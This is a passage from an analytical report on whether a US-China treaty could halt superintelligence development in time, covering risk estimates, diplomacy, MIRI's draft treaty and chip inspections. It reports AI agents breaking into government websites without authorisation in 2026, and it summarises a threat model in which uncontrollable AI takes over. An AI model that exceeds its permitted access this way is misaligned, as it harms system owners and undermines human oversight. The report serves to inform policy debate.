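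Preparation could save a lot of time, but the gains depend on which chain of tasks is longer:

- Paying for the remedy without waiting for the treaty saves 14 months, by bringing the finish forward from month 39 to month 25.
- If researchers have already studied the microbe's relatives and can meet a 100-day target, development takes about three months instead of 11.
- If supply is what limits distribution, doubling factory capacity cuts it from 13 months to six or seven.

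With all three, the remedy is in use by about month 11 but the treaty takes until month 15, so more laboratories would not bring the finish any closer. A draft treaty and inspection methods that the powers had already tested might shorten a 33-month negotiation to 12 months, and provisional application would remove the wait for ratification. Both measures cost very little compared with factories, but neither can make a government want the deal.

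One might give the powers a 30% chance of holding back in time, and the remedy a 60% chance of arriving in time if they do. The 60% has to assume restraint, because powers that can agree to hold back are also more likely to share research, and the pause leaves more time. The combined chance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. If the chance of restraint could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the combined chance ranges from 6% to 30%, which is probably as precise as the record allows. Even a remedy that was certain to work would raise the original 18% only to 30%, because the four powers would still have to stop.

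## Advanced AI as the present case

Advanced AI is the danger people most often describe as leaving only a few years to act. As with the ore-extracting microbe in the invented case, rival powers are developing it because it is useful, and some experts think that continuing would end in a worldwide catastrophe. But experts disagree about the danger of AI and how much time is left, whereas in the invented case they agreed on both the danger and the 36 months remaining.

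### How large and how near the danger is

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Engineers train AI systems with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system would do in a new situation. If a superintelligence ended up with goals that conflict with people's, humans might be unable to stop it.

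Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that there may be little time to act. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, each generation could help build the next, and superintelligence might follow within months or a few years. The independent forecasters they cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research.

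In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the time to act began then and ends when AI research is automated, it is about five to ten years long. More than three and a half of those years had passed by December 2026.

Many researchers expect less danger and more time. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI surpassed humans at every task, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance. The respondents gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, though they answered before three years of rapid progress and many would probably give an earlier date now. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

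The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). This is persuasive for hospitals and law firms, but less so for AI companies, which can use their own systems the day they finish them. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that AI has already begun to improve itself within the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. However, AI that helps with research may still be far from running it alone, and experiments need computing power as well as ideas. The most important disagreement between the two camps is probably over how quickly AI can speed up its own development, and past technologies offer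 little evidence on this.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, entered outside computer systems without authorisation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* adds that they also entered several US government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models.

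These break-ins were a warning event with a clear cause, because the company admitted what its agents had done. They are good evidence that AI companies cannot always keep their agents within set limits, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take power. A sceptic can treat them as security failures that engineers will fix, but Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody would get the chance to fix the same failure in a superintelligence.

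When the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1%, astronomers had to warn the United Nations, but no rule agreed in advance set out what governments should do next. AI companies have also written thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but mostly for themselves, and they can change them.

A similar incident between the United States and China could be dangerous even if the agents did little damage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if one country's agents got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how the first country's government could show that it had not ordered an attack.

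### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Both published further warnings on 30 November. Companies that want to slow down have the same problem as rival states, because a company that slows down alone mostly loses customers to the others.

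Leading Chinese experts rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong that week. According to DonanımHaber, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development comes before everything else. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with their own interests. He recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting.

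Gong's suspicion is understandable. At about the same time, Amodei was urging Congress to ban exports of the most advanced chips to China, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*. Amodei may sincerely think that the slowdown and the export ban would both make the world safer, but a Chinese official could easily conclude that the slowdown is aimed at China.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

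The US and Chinese governments have moved quickly on smaller matters. The dates below come mainly from *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* (UA.News).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 21 September | Officials discuss AI for the first time in this series, during trade talks |
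| Late September | Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 2–3 November | Defence officials hold the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication |
| 16 November | The United States tightens its controls on AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and promise more cooperation on AI |
| 27 November | Date set for the next AI dialogue |

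Both sides confirmed the November date, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The incident channel needs details before it can be useful. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese state-media commentary account, wanted the November talks to settle which events a government must report, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

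After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is wider than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the new understanding (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Satellite images of a missile launch, for example, can't show whether a person or a program approved it.

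These measures resemble the Chernobyl notification convention, which governments also agreed to within months because it required little of them. The measures don't limit what anyone may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". At Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026) that Trump later said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

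### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft of a much stronger agreement, which would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They think learning how could take decades, and they acknowledge that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council that other powers could join later. Every country would eventually have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two powers stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would offer reluctant countries security and access to computing for permitted uses, or threaten them with sanctions. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous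 project themselves.

The treaty's main limit is on the computation used to train a system, measured in basic arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers could train freely below 10²² FLOP and would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Larger training runs would be illegal. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing systems, so the treaty would mainly restrict new ones.

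A limit on computation would not be enough, because better methods can produce more capable AI with the same amount of computation. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, so they set the limits low. This kind of uncertainty destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments when players had to choose their own contributions. A fixed legal limit gives governments a definite line to enforce, although they would still have to agree on where to set it.

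### What inspectors could find

Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Under the draft, governments would locate existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and informers, and would track new ones from the factory. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

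A rough calculation of what this rule would prevent assumes that each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The largest models had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025.

| Hidden H100 chips | Cost | Power | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 22 kilowatts | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
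| 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

A government could probably hide 1,000 chips, which use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, and break the upper limit in under a month. But the resulting system would be far behind existing ones. To get ahead quickly, the government would need something like the 100,000-chip site, which satellites and electricity records could reveal. For now, the need for such large data centres gives the other side time to notice a breach and respond.

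Better methods would shorten that time. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after two years 1,000 hidden chips could do in eight or nine months what would have taken them six years. The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research limits, which inspectors would find hardest to check because a new training method can be a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check these limits, but the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for well over a decade before any scientist defected.

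Inspectors at monitored sites would have to tell whether chips were training a new system or running an old one. Companies increasingly train systems by letting them attempt tasks and learn from the results, which looks much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to tell the two apart, but engineers still have to develop them, and until then inspectors would need continuous physical access. Governments could therefore start counting chips and watching large data centres now, but they cannot yet check remotely what each chip is doing.

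Current policy both helps and hinders this. The Chip Security Act, a bill Amodei supports, would require exported chips to confirm their location. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American chips will still provide about 65% of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, nearly half of it rented abroad, HK01 reports. Washington could offer China more of these chips in return for inspections. Instead, its November rules restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips too. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy, as it tries to develop its own. If China makes more of its own chips, Washington will have less to offer and outsiders will find it harder to count China's chips.

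### How the limits would end

A treaty that bans a profitable technology also needs a believable way to lift the ban. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign a treaty with a computing limit like MIRI's and raise the limit in steps as the danger fell. He recommends keeping the first limit for a fixed period while a new organisation, founded at the start, works out what developers must show before they may train larger systems.

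It is difficult to find the right test for ending a treaty that pauses AI development. Governments could ask experts whether the risk of extinction had fallen enough, but they may not trust the answer, and companies that want to resume would lobby for a yes. Governments could instead list technical problems that researchers must solve first, such as proving mathematically that a system will not behave in certain ways. Such a proof is easier to verify than the experts' judgment but might leave out an important risk. A fixed expiry date avoids arguments over whether a test has been met, but developers who expect the treaty to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race.

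Finke would also let a country withdraw on about four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider suddenly obtaining enough chips to draw level. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. This exit might persuade nervous governments to sign, but each would then know that its rival could lawfully resume within months. The notice period is also shorter than the roughly seven-month lead Finke attributes to American models, so if Washington gave notice, China would have little time to catch up.

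### The case against an international halt

AI might cure diseases and make people richer, and a long halt would delay these benefits. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths, equal to about 0.75% of the people alive today. By that measure, the halt is justified if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% should therefore oppose it, but someone who puts it at 10% should support a halt even if it removes only a tenth of the risk. Most of the argument over benefits is therefore about the size of the danger and whether a treaty would reduce it.

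Critics also fear that a halt would concentrate power, since Washington and Beijing would decide which research is legal and could use inspections to spy on competitors or dissidents. Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian control but think it is smaller than the risk on the present course. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) makes clear that concentration is already a problem, because a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. It also cites a 2024 United Nations count in which seven wealthy countries belonged to all seven main international AI initiatives and about a hundred countries belonged to none. Still, a company can lose customers or be taken to court, whereas nobody could easily overrule two superpowers that agreed. Checks on large data centres seem a modest intrusion on citizens and on countries that follow the superpowers'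 lead, but questioning scientists about their ideas is far more intrusive.

Cheating is a stronger objection because the treaty would be weakest where progress is easiest to hide. A halt might even leave secret military projects as the only advanced ones. Supporters of a halt can reply that secret projects are also possible today, and that a government afraid of exposure would have to work with fewer chips and scientists. That reply holds for some years, but it weakens if AI methods keep improving.

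Many American officials object that a halt would give up their country's lead. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen, arguing that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but a weaker objection to a verified halt that also binds China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would still give up more than China under such a halt. However, a lead of about seven months offers little protection if the danger comes from America's own systems.

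### Which conditions are in place

AI clearly meets one of the five conditions that have helped turn a shock into an agreement: the harm crosses borders, as the break-in at the Australian portal showed. The cause of the 2026 incidents is clear, but experts still dispute whether the same weakness could lead to extinction.

No institution has inspectors for AI or the power to limit its training. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, several countries founded AI safety institutes, but Chesterman notes that the British and American ones were renamed within two years and that the 2025 summit dropped "safety" from its title. The new dialogue between the United States and China could lead to a stronger arrangement, and a channel for communicating about incidents would give officials practice working together.

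Political interests align on reporting incidents and perhaps on testing models, but not on limiting models. That could change in Washington, where Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a treaty would need many Republican votes in the Senate.

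A solution is partly available. Governments have a draft treaty and could start counting chips, but they lack reliable remote checks. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and a halt would only give researchers time to find out.

If both governments wanted a treaty in December 2026, they might negotiate it in 12 months, as with New START, and bring it into force two months later, as with the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Finding the chips and installing inspectors might take another 12 months, though no past case shows how long this would take. The limits would apply after 26 months, in February 2029. If the window closes at the end of 2028, that is a month too late. If it closes at the end of 2033, the two governments could take almost five years to decide that they want a treaty and still have time to make it work.
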